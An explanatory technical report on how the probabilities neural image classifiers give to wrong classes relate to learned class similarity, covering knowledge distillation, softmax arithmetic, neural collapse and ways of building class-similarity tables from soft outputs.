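# What the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes reveal about the similarities it has learned

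## What is the probability on wrong classes, and why did anyone look at it?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from many pictures labeled with the correct class. Given a new picture, the network returns a probability for every class on the list. People who only want an answer take the class with the largest probability and ignore the rest, but the rest are not random. For a photograph of a dog, a typical network gives "cat" a higher probability than "teapot", even though its training labels contained no information about dogs being more like cats. Researchers often take the probabilities on wrong classes as evidence of which classes the network has learned to treat as similar.

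### From a picture to a list of probabilities

The documentation of Keras, a software library for neural networks, shows the output of ResNet50, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, for a picture of an elephant. The three highest probabilities, rounded, are 0.827 for "Indian elephant", 0.112 for "tusker" and 0.061 for "African elephant". The other 997 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a combined probability of about 0.00014.

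The network reaches these numbers in stages. The picture passes through many layers of arithmetic, and the layer just before the end leaves a list of 2,048 numbers. This list is the representation of the picture. For each class the network also holds a class weight vector, a list of the same length that training has adjusted. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and adding one more learned constant (the bias of that class) gives the raw score for the class, its logit:

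z_j = w_j · h + b_j

Here h is the representation, w_j the weight vector of class j and b_j its bias. Logits can take any value, negative ones included. To turn them into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The full list of probabilities for one picture is called the soft output.

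Suppose a classifier has four classes, and a photograph of a dog produces the logits in the second column below. The numbers are invented, but a real network does the same arithmetic.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 | Probability at T = 1 if the dog logit were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 0.946 | 0.528 | 0.704 |
| cat | 5 | 0.047 | 0.249 | 0.259 |
| cow | 3 | 0.006 | 0.151 | 0.035 |
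| car | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.071 | 0.002 |

"Dog" is the target class, meaning the class on the photograph's label, and the other three are wrong classes. In the last column, the network gives "dog" less probability, and all three wrong classes gain probability in proportion. "Cat" has about 7.4 times the probability of "cow" in both T = 1 columns. That ratio is exp(5 − 3), which does not depend on the dog logit.

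It is therefore useful to set the target aside and rescale the rest to sum to one. The result is the wrong-class distribution. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, write it, for target class t and temperature 1, as

q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k) = p_j / (1 − p_t)

The target's logit does not appear in the middle expression. In the dog example, the wrong-class distribution is 0.876 for "cat", 0.119 for "cow" and 0.006 for "car", whether the dog logit is 8 or 6. For the elephant, if "Indian elephant" is the right label, "tusker" gets 0.647 of the remaining probability and "African elephant" gets 0.352. A soft output therefore contains two separate quantities, the probability the network gives the target and the way it divides the rest among the wrong classes. They are separate only in the formula. In a real network, all the logits come from one representation,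 so a change in training that moves one will usually move the others too.

### Copying a large model into a small one

Interest in these numbers grew out of an engineering problem. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models (an ensemble) gives better accuracy than any one of them, but running them all takes a lot of computation. In 2006 Rich Caruana and two collaborators published a solution called model compression. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, a later paper by Ba and Caruana, describes the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model, collecting its scores, and training a small model to reproduce them. The small networks had as little as a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate.

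Ba and Caruana trained the student on the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities so that it would learn from the scores of all the classes. In their example, a teacher gives three classes logits of 10, 20 and 30. After the softmax, the first class has a probability of about two in a billion, the second about five in 100,000, and the third nearly 1. A student trained on these probabilities will fit the third and in effect ignore the other two, while one trained on the logits has to fit all three.

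Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, at Google, worked on the same problem but paid more attention to the wrong answers. Their motive, Vinyals recalled in Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025), was that ordinary training penalised mistaking a dog for a fox as much as mistaking it for a pizza. The three suspected that a large ensemble still contained information about which mistakes were less bad.

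*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gives the best-known illustration of what these probabilities reveal. A network that sees a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but it gives "carrot" a far lower one. Similarly, a network may give one handwritten 2 a much higher probability of being a 3 than a 7, and another 2 the reverse, even though it is almost certain that both are 2s. According to the paper, these ratios define "a rich similarity structure over the data".

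The method they built on this idea is distillation. It starts with a trained network, the teacher, and a set of inputs, which can be the original training set or unlabeled pictures. The teacher produces a soft output for each input at a temperature T high enough that the small probabilities are no longer negligible. A second network, the student, then trains at the same temperature to produce the same soft output. Where labels exist, a second loss term trains the student to predict them at temperature 1, usually with a considerably lower weight. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual form of the objective as L = α·L_CE + β·L_KD, where L_CE is the ordinary loss on the labels, L_KD is the KL divergence of the student's soft output from the teacher's (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and α and β are the weights. The gradients from the soft term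 shrink roughly as 1/T², so they are multiplied by T² to keep the two terms balanced. After training, the student runs at temperature 1 like any other network.

Caruana's approach is a limiting case of this one. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If both sets of logits average zero for each picture, the gradient on the student's logit z_j is then roughly (z_j − v_j)/(N·T²), where v_j is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes, so training at a very high temperature is close to matching logits. At lower temperatures, the teacher's most negative logits have much less effect on the student's training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean thought this might be an advantage, since the teacher's training hardly constrains those logits and they could be mostly noise. For the same reason, the smallest probabilities may not be good evidence of the similarities a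 classifier has learned.

Zhao and colleagues later showed how the wrong-class distribution sits inside the distillation loss. Leaving temperature aside, the KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = target part + (1 − p_t) × KL(q_teacher ‖ q_student)

The target part compares only the probabilities that the two networks give to the right class. The second part compares how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes, and its weight is the total probability the teacher gives to those classes. For the elephant picture that weight would be 0.17. For a teacher that gives the right class a probability of 0.999, it would be 0.001, so at temperature 1 the student would learn almost nothing about how the teacher divides the remainder.

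The method worked well in the first experiments. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the soft outputs of a larger network, which made 67. According to Quanta Magazine, a conference still rejected the paper, which had been cited more than 25,000 times by July 2025.

### "Dark knowledge"

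Hinton calls what the student gains in this way dark knowledge, by analogy with dark matter. The phrase does not appear in the 2015 paper, but it is the title of a 2014 talk whose slides are available as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, *Dark knowledge*. The slides include a table much like the one above, with softened probabilities of 0.3 for the target, "dog", and 0.2 for "cat", 0.05 for "cow" and 0.005 for "car". Quanta Magazine reported these as one model's calculation, but they add up to only 0.555, which suggests they are an illustration rather than a measurement. The slides' soft outputs for individual digits are more informative, and have captions such as "this 2 resembles 4 and 7". The speakers commented that the large network learns a similarity metric for the digits even though it was not explicitly trained to learn one.

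The term "dark knowledge" was broad at first. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015) explained it as information hidden inside the teacher that distillation can move into the student, without saying what the information is about. Recent usage is often narrower. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) defines dark knowledge as the similarity structure in the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, and *Beyond Dark Knowledge* likewise describes soft outputs as encoding relationships between classes. Because the narrow definition already includes similarity, it is easy to miss that the hidden information might concern something else, as the broad definition allows.

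### The inference, and three things it can mean

When a network gives class B more probability than class C on images of class A, researchers infer that it has learned that A is more like B than like C.

The example of the handwritten 2s is about single images, where one 2 looks like a 3 and another looks like a 7. The BMW example is about whole classes, such as cars, garbage trucks and carrots. Going from images to classes takes an extra step, averaging over many images of a class, and the average may describe few of them well. If half the 2s resemble a 3 and half resemble a 7, the mean soft output describes a digit that resembles both.

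The larger difficulty is that "A is more like B" can be a claim about the data, the outputs or the representation. As a claim about the data, it means that pictures of A have more in common with pictures of B than with pictures of C, whichever network processes them. As a claim about the outputs, it adds little to the original observation that this network tends to give B a higher probability than C when shown pictures of A. As a claim about the representation, it means that pictures of A produce activations inside the network that are closer to those for B than to those for C. The phrase "similarity structure over the data" in the 2015 paper suggests the first reading, while the learned "similarity metric" in the slides sounds more like the third.

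These can differ, and one reason is the bias term in the logit. Suppose that for some picture the product w · h is the same for B and C, so that the picture's representation favours neither, but the bias of B is larger by 2. At temperature 1, B then receives about 7.4 times the probability of C. That gap would come entirely from the biases, not from how the network represents the picture. Biases of this size do occur. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean corrected a student network trained without any 3s by adding 3.5 to the bias of that class, which multiplies its odds against every other class by 33.

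The softmax also discards information. Ba and Caruana point out that logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 20 and 30, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two pictures can therefore get identical probabilities even though the teacher represents them quite differently.

Kang and Kim's paper shows how easily the readings run together. They attribute the pattern among wrong classes to the boundaries the teacher has learned, and later propose that it reflects properties of the dataset that do not depend on the teacher. To test the second idea they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each class they took a large network's average soft output on the test images, and compared it with how often smaller networks, trained without any teacher, mistook that class for each of the others. With the target class left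 out, the two tables had a correlation of 0.85. A stricter measure, the share of probability that the two tables place on the same wrong classes, averaged only 0.38. (It divides the overlap by the combined total, so identical tables would score 1.)

The large and small networks agree on the broad trend but much less on the amounts. The trend is not a quirk of one network, which fits the interpretation that it comes from the data. But all of these networks learned from the same pictures and labels, so the shared pattern could come from the pictures themselves or from something else their training has in common. The comparison also covers only the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show how they represent the pictures internally.

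Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) state their assumption more explicitly in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*. Their method trains a network on its own accumulated soft outputs, so that "cat" features in a picture of a dog count as evidence for "cat". They state that the predictions capture semantic knowledge, assuming that the model learns to extract relevant features. That assumption is reasonable for a training method, and one can check it by seeing whether accuracy improves, but it would be circular for someone using the soft outputs to find out which features a network has learned.

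## Why does training on single labels leave traces of similarity?

The labels don't rank the wrong classes, so any graded pattern in those classes' probabilities must come from the pictures, or from how the network computes its logits and how training adjusts them.

### Shared features

The ratio of two wrong classes depends only on the difference between their logits, as in the earlier four-class example. At temperature 1, its logarithm is

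ln(p_j / p_k) = z_j − z_k = (w_j − w_k) · h + (b_j − b_k)

To see how this produces similarity, suppose that the dog photograph in that example has the representation h = (2, 1, 0), whose entries measure fur, floppy ears and wheels, and that all biases are zero. The class weight vectors below then give the same logits as before.

| Class | Weight on fur | Weight on ears | Weight on wheels | Logit |
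|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fur in the picture raises the logits of both "dog" and "cat", because both classes have a large weight on fur. "Cat" and "cow" have the same weight on ears, so ears don't affect the ratio of their probabilities, and the factor of 7.4 comes entirely from fur. For a short-haired dog with h = (0.5, 1, 0), the factor would be only about 1.6. The ratio between the probabilities of two wrong classes depends only on features that the network weights differently for those two classes. The same arithmetic applies to a real representation, though most of its hundreds or thousands of entries don't correspond to anything as simple as fur.

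Training tends to produce shared features because one feature can help distinguish several pairs of classes. A fur detector helps separate both dogs and cats from cars, so both classes end up with weight on it.

### The training signal

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

L = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

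The derivative of L with respect to a wrong class's logit is p_j, the probability of that class. For the target's logit, it is −(1 − p_t). Each training step moves the logits in the opposite direction to these derivatives, so it pushes down the logit of a wrong class with probability 0.01 a hundred times as hard as that of one with probability 0.0001. If the elephant picture in the Keras documentation were a training picture labelled "Indian elephant", the push on "tusker" would be about 800,000 times the average push on the 997 classes outside the top three.

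Correcting small probabilities also barely lowers the loss. Reducing a wrong class's probability to zero lowers the loss by roughly that probability. Moving a class from one in a million to one in a billion therefore changes its ratio to every other wrong class by a factor of a thousand, but lowers the loss by only about a millionth.

This is why *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* treats very negative logits as possible noise. Hinton and his co-authors thought these logits might also contain useful information, and left the question of which effect was larger to experiment. On MNIST, a student with only 30 units in each hidden layer learned best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which give very negative logits less influence than higher temperatures do. For students with 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. This suggests that very negative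 logits make learning harder for a student too small to fit everything, but it doesn't show that they are pure noise.

They are unlikely to be pure noise, because the logits of one picture also depend on what the network learns from other pictures. Consider a training step on a cat picture with representation h_u, and look only at the last layer. The step adds η(1 − p_cat)·h_u to the weight vector of "cat", where η is the learning rate, and adds η(1 − p_cat) to its bias. For a dog picture with representation h_o, the logit of "cat" then changes by

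η(1 − p_cat)(h_u · h_o + 1)

Training on a cat picture raises the "cat" logit of a dog picture more when the network's representations of the two pictures overlap more. Training on the dog picture lowers that logit, but only in proportion to the probability of "cat", so this effect weakens as the probability falls. Similarly, the "teapot" logit of a dog picture comes mostly from what the network has learned from teapots and from objects it confuses with teapots.

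Without this link between pictures, the loss on a single picture would slowly level the probabilities of the wrong classes. Suppose that the four logits of the dog photograph could move freely. Under very small training steps, exp(−z_j) would then rise by the same amount for every wrong class. It starts at 0.007 for "cat", 0.050 for "cow" and 1 for "car". Once each has risen by 1, "cat" is only 1.04 times as probable as "cow", down from 7.4 times, and about twice as probable as "car", down from 148 times. The levelling is so slow that by this stage the three wrong classes together have a probability of only about one in eight million. Networks whose training stops earlier, or whose logits cannot move independently, keep some of the differences.

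### Ambiguous pictures

Some probability on wrong classes reflects real uncertainty. Suppose that 70% of the pictures that look like a certain blurred photograph have the label "cat" and 30% have the label "dog". The average loss over these pictures is −0.7 ln p_cat − 0.3 ln p_dog, which is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.7 and 0.3. In general, if p* stands for the true frequencies of the labels given the picture, the average loss equals a fixed amount plus the KL divergence of the network's output from p*. That divergence is zero only when the output matches the frequencies. (CIFAR10H, a collection that summarises the labels of many human annotators, is one attempt to estimate these frequencies.)

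A training set usually contains each picture once, with one label, so the loss is lowest when the network puts all the probability on that label, even if the picture is ambiguous. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) studied how outputs can still come close to the true frequencies. They trained small networks on an artificial three-class problem with known frequencies and tracked the output for each example. For clear examples, the output moved straight towards the label. For an ambiguous example with an unlikely label, it first moved towards the true frequencies and only later turned towards the label.

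Their explanation extends the last-layer calculation above to all layers. How much a training step on one example changes the output for another depends on the first example's remaining error and on how similar the two are to the network at that point. Early in training, nearly every example has a large error, so similar examples together pull an example's output towards their average label. Later, the network classifies most of them well, so their pull weakens and the example's own label becomes the main influence. This path was harder to see on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the output for one hard picture fluctuated so much that the raw values showed no pattern. The output at a single point in training can therefore be a poor guide to an ambiguous picture, and Ren and colleagues recommend a moving average of the outputs over training.

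A network can rank "garbage truck" above "carrot" for a clear photograph of a BMW, although the label frequencies for an unambiguous picture are one for the target and zero for every other class. If the network's outputs matched these frequencies, wrong classes would get no probability and there would be no ratios to interpret. Even if no picture is perfectly clear and labelling mistakes involve garbage trucks slightly more often than carrots, ImageNet has only about 1,200 training pictures per class, far too few to estimate frequencies of one in a million.

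Shared parts of the input are enough to create graded similarity, even when no input is ambiguous. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each input consists of an identification number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Every input determines its label exactly, and nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" and "red square" have something in common. Even so, by about epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), inputs with the same colour or shape had similar representations. This was true of inputs with different labels, so the similarity was not just a by-product of each label forming its own group.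 The experiment measured representations, not output probabilities, but the formula for the logits connects the two.

### Neural collapse

If training continues for long enough, the pattern can in principle disappear. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after a network classifies essentially all its training pictures correctly and training goes on reducing the loss. They trained 480 networks, covering three types of architecture and seven image collections, and found that the last layer tends towards a very simple arrangement. They called this neural collapse. It has four parts:

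- The representations of all training pictures in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means become equally long and form equal angles with each other. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron.
- Each class weight vector points in the same direction as its class mean, with the same scale factor for every class.
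- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's representation.

Perfect collapse would make the wrong-class distribution uniform. To see why, write m_c for the mean of class c minus the overall mean μ, r for the common length of these vectors, and N for the number of classes. The vectors m_c add up to zero. Multiplying that sum by m_t gives r² from the target class and N − 1 equal terms from the other classes, so each of those terms must be −r²/(N − 1). A collapsed picture of class t has the representation h = μ + m_t, and the weight vector of class j is α·m_j for some scale factor α. For every wrong class, the logit is therefore

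z_j = α m_j · (μ + m_t) + b_j = −αr²/(N − 1) + (α m_j · μ + b_j)

The first term is the same for all wrong classes. The term in brackets must also be the same for every class, because the nearest-mean rule requires the boundary between two classes to lie halfway between their means. All wrong-class logits are therefore equal, and at any temperature each wrong class gets exactly 1/(N − 1) of the probability not given to the correct class. For a dog picture, "cat" and "teapot" would get the same probability. Papyan and colleagues similarly noted that in the fully collapsed state, no two classes are easier to confuse than any other two.

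Much of the theory behind collapse uses a model that treats every picture's representation as a free variable, as the review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) explains. The symmetrical arrangement gives the lowest loss in this model. But the model leaves out the pictures themselves, so its representations, like the free logits in the calculation above, cannot reflect similarity in the data. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) partly answers this objection by proving that, when training penalises large weights, the best solutions for deep ResNets and transformers are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. Ordinary training may not reach these solutions.

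### Which similarities collapse removes

Collapse has two separate effects on the wrong-class distribution. If e is the difference between a picture's representation and its class mean, so that h = μ_t + e, the log-ratio of two wrong classes splits into two parts:

ln(p_j / p_k) = [(w_j − w_k) · μ_t + (b_j − b_k)] + (w_j − w_k) · e

The part in square brackets is the same for every picture of class t, so it can record that dogs in general are more like cats than like cars. The other part varies from picture to picture and can record that one handwritten 2 looks like a 3 and another like a 7. A network can lose one kind of similarity and keep the other, because the first part vanishes when the class means and weight vectors are equally spaced, while the second vanishes when the network maps all pictures of a class to one point.

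Research on label smoothing fits this division. This training method mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes, which draws the network's representations of pictures in the same class into a tight cluster. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training pictures the network has received. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then declined slowly, especially with label smoothing, and networks trained with label smoothing were poor teachers. A later paper, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), argued in response that the method reduces variation within a class but preserves the relations between classes. Both findings can be true because the first concerns single pictures and the second concerns whole classes.

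Even a nearly collapsed representation can retain a lot of detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on these five labels until the standard measures indicated collapse. Within each of the five clusters, the pictures still formed two smaller groups that matched the original classes, and these groups were still visible after 1,000 epochs. To recover ten labels without using the originals, the researchers reduced the representations to two dimensions and split each cluster in two with a standard clustering algorithm. A linear classifier trained on the recovered labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained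 on all ten labels. (Clustering does not identify which group is which class, so they reported accuracy for the best matching.)

This is strong evidence that the representation keeps information about the pictures that was not in the labels. It is weaker evidence about wrong-class probabilities, because the network had no separate outputs for airplanes and dogs. The difference between the two groups affects the output probabilities only to the extent that it lies along a difference between weight vectors. Also, t-SNE, which was used to reduce the representations to two dimensions, can make small gaps look large.

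In another experiment in the same paper, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, giving 20 labels. The two labels from each class covered the same kind of picture, and only chance decided which one a picture got. Early in training, the representations moved towards ten clusters instead of 20. At the end, labels from the same class were still closer to each other than to the rest, though less clearly than before, so the labels were not equally spaced.

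The detail that survives depends on how different the pictures are. When the researchers trained a network on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which collect related classes, it separated bicycles and motorcycles from the buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same group, but kept the two mixed together. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. When the researchers grouped the classes at random, the network separated the classes within each group much better. On the merged CIFAR-10 labels, the effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

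### How complete is collapse in practice?

Recent measurements on training pictures range from almost complete collapse to none. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained simple networks with six hidden layers for 300 epochs, using a squared-error loss that encourages collapse. The table gives two measures, averaged over ten runs, that would both be zero under perfect collapse.

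| Training pictures | Spread within classes, before training | After training | Departure from equal spacing, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

The spread within classes fell by factors of several hundred or more, while the departure from equal spacing between classes fell only three- to sevenfold. So these networks had lost most of the differences between pictures of the same class, but some classes could still be closer together than others. The spacing measure doesn't show whether the remaining unevenness follows visual similarity, and some of it could come from class means of unequal length.

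*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small image transformer came closer to equal spacing on MNIST, departing from it by about 0.05. But its spread within classes levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021 and did not fall below 0.01 in 800 epochs.

Networks keep more variation within each class on harder tasks and under ordinary training schedules. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original study by Papyan and his colleagues, the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. The original study also used no data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips), which is common in current training and adds variation within each class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked an image network and a language network on two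 datasets each, and found no strong evidence of collapse at the standard length of training. After more than three times as many steps, the variation within classes was still not approaching zero.

The strength of collapse also varies with the type of network. On ImageNet, *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) found much stronger collapse in two transformers with about 87 million parameters each than in ResNets with 12 and 26 million. The paper attributes this to size, longer training and lower learning rates, but its comparison did not vary these separately. Size alone may contribute, since *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) reports that larger teachers give less varied wrong-class logits.

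*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that related classes still form local groups in the last layer of supervised ImageNet classifiers, so equal spacing describes these networks poorly. The broad groups recurred across architectures, though the finer order of neighbours varied.

The timing also fits the idea that similarity comes first and collapse later. In the colour-and-shape language, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis found that the early similarity weakened over 10,000 epochs, most clearly in the larger models, as the labels moved towards equal spacing. Image networks show a milder version of this decline. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) compared networks' mistakes with similarity in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The agreement rose quickly, peaked around epoch 25, and then either settled at once or fell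 somewhat first. Artificial languages of 800 examples are much easier to fit completely than photographs, which may explain why similarity fades further in the artificial languages.

Most of these figures describe training pictures. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured both training and test pictures, for several architectures on five image collections. They trained every network until its training loss was close to zero. The variation within classes became very small on many, but not all, of the training sets, and it never became negligible on test pictures. They also argue that full collapse on test pictures is unrealistic. If every new picture landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, whatever the size of the training set, one could get the best possible classification from a network trained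 on only ten examples.

When Hui and colleagues increased a CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures, the variation within classes grew on the training pictures and shrank on the test pictures. This is consistent with a theoretical result in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025), which puts an upper limit on the gap between the variation in a class's training pictures and the variation in all pictures of that class. The limit halves when the number of training pictures per class quadruples.

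A researcher who wants to know which other classes a particular picture resembles will therefore usually learn more from test pictures than from training pictures. Kang and Kim used test pictures to compare large and small networks. In distillation, however, the teacher often produces soft outputs for the pictures it was trained on, where collapse has removed the most of this information.

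## How is a table of class similarities computed from soft outputs?

A class-similarity matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can output. Each entry measures how strongly the network associates pictures of the row's class with the column's class. The simplest way to fill in the table is to count mistakes, which gives a confusion matrix.

### Counting mistakes and averaging probabilities

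*Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) gives the confusion matrix of a VGG16 network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, 1,000 from each class. The network made only 599 mistakes, and 133 of them were between cats and dogs. Of the 90 entries for wrong classes, 22 are zero. The network mistook 22 of the 1,000 cars for trucks, three for ships, two for airplanes and one for a frog. It never mistook a car for a bird, cat, deer, dog or horse, so the counts can't rank those five classes by similarity to cars, and the entry for frogs depends on a single picture.

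The shortage gets worse with more classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes. Huang, Zhen and Liu trained AlexNet, an early image network, to 51% accuracy on this set in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* (2021). That leaves about 25 mistakes per class to spread over 999 wrong classes, so at least 97% of the entries must be zero. A more accurate network would leave even more entries at zero.

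Soft outputs solve this problem because they give data on pictures that the network classifies correctly. For true class t and output class j, the usual entry is the mean probability

M_tj = (1/n_t) Σ p_j(x)

where the sum runs over the n_t pictures x of class t. (Counting mistakes uses the same formula, but replaces the largest probability with 1 and all the others with 0.) If the network gives a car a probability of 0.98 for "car", the other 0.02 still contributes to the table.

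Small counts also affect Kang and Kim's comparison, described earlier, of a large network's mean soft outputs with smaller networks' mistakes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, and the smaller networks were right on about 76% of them, which leaves about 24 mistakes per class to fill the 99 entries in each row. The two tables shared only 0.38 of their probability, and some of the difference could be counting noise. The cosine similarity of their rows, which depends more on the large entries, averaged 0.76.

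### Which pictures to use

Training pictures are a poor choice for the reasons given in the previous section, and the same problem arises with text. In *GoiBERT*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a Vietnamese language model with 559 million parameters as a teacher. They argue that a model this large fits its training examples so closely that its outputs on them are nearly all-or-nothing. They therefore divided the training set into five parts and trained five versions of the teacher, each on four parts. Each version produced soft outputs only for the part left out of its training.

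This technique is called cross-fitting. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) recommends it for overfitted teachers and reports that, together with a second correction, it improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 1.5% in such cases. *Confident Learning* (2019), which uses predicted probabilities to estimate how often one class carries another's label, also requires predictions on unseen examples. The drawback for a similarity table is that the outputs come from five networks trained on different data, so the table describes what the training method tends to produce, not what one particular network has learned. To study one network, a researcher needs pictures it was not trained on.

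The next choice is whether to include pictures that the network misclassifies. Kang and Kim included them. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) and *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) average only the correctly classified ones. Leaving out the mistakes protects the table from wrongly labelled pictures, since a truck labelled "dog" would otherwise add a probability near 1 to the entry for dogs and trucks. It also limits the influence of each picture, because a wrong class can't get more than half the probability when the labelled class has the highest. But it removes the cats that look most like dogs, and it removes more pictures from classes the network often misclassifies. Computing the table both ways is worthwhile, because a pair of classes that stands out in both doesn't stand out just because of a few mistakes.

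The way a method summarises the pictures can also make the table depend on very few of them. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) took the mean soft output for each class of correctly classified MNIST training digits and adjusted these means with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then measured the distance from each test picture's soft output to the mean of every other class. For each pair of classes, it kept only the smallest distance, took its reciprocal and rescaled each row to sum to one. Each distance therefore comes from a single picture, even though the test set had 1.21 million pictures, most of them blurred, noisy or otherwise altered. Such a table can show whether any 2 got a soft output close to the mean for 7s, but not whether 2s generally do.

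### Probabilities or their logarithms

Mean probabilities can also depend heavily on a few pictures. Suppose a network gives 99 of 100 dog pictures a probability of 0.01 for "cat" and 0.0001 for "truck". The last picture shows a dog sitting in a truck, and gets 0.98 for "truck" and 0.001 for "cat". Both classes then have a mean probability of about 0.0099, so dogs seem as similar to trucks as to cats.

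Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives a different answer. The mean log-probability is −4.63 for "cat" and −9.12 for "truck", which makes "cat" about 89 times as probable as "truck" for a typical dog picture. Averaging the probabilities themselves is better for predicting how often the network will confuse two classes, while averaging their logarithms is better for describing how it treats most pictures of a class.

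The second average also has a simple connection to the network's last layer. Averaging the earlier formula for the log-ratio over the pictures of class t gives

mean of ln p_j − mean of ln p_k = (w_j − w_k) · μ_t + (b_j − b_k)

where μ_t is the mean representation of those pictures. This is the part of the log-ratio that the previous section found to be the same for every picture of a class. A table of mean probabilities has no such formula, and a change of temperature can even reorder its entries.

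Logarithms give full weight to tiny probabilities, which training hardly constrains, so low entries in a log-probability table are less reliable than high ones. Some published charts look like log-probability tables but are not. The heatmaps of Adelöw and colleagues, for example, show mean probabilities on a logarithmic colour scale, so a few unusual pictures can still dominate an entry.

### The class mean and what it leaves out

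Adelöw and colleagues use class means to divide each soft output into two parts. If M_t is the row of mean probabilities for class t, the soft output for a picture x of that class is

f(x) = M_t + δ(x)

The deviation δ(x) is the difference between this picture's output and the average output for its class. Its entries sum to zero, and it averages to zero over the pictures in the class. As with the two parts of the log-ratio in the previous section, the class mean can show how the network responds to dogs in general, and the deviation can show how it responds to one particular dog.

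For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the class means grouped the animals and also linked birds with airplanes. Larger networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet showed similar patterns, but individual pictures deviated more.

A large deviation can reflect how sure the network is of the correct class, rather than an unusually strong resemblance to another class. The two dog photographs in the four-class example at the start of this report have "dog" logits of 8 and 6, and their probabilities for "cat" are 0.047 and 0.259. The mean is 0.153, so the deviations are −0.106 and +0.106. Yet the two photographs have exactly the same wrong-class distribution, and the network is only less sure that the second one is a dog.

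This matters for one of the paper's conclusions. Networks trained with the new method had larger deviations than ordinary ones, which Adelöw and colleagues take as a sign that the method helps networks learn details of individual pictures. But the method also makes networks less confident, which could account for some of the difference. Applying the same split to wrong-class distributions would remove the effect of confidence.

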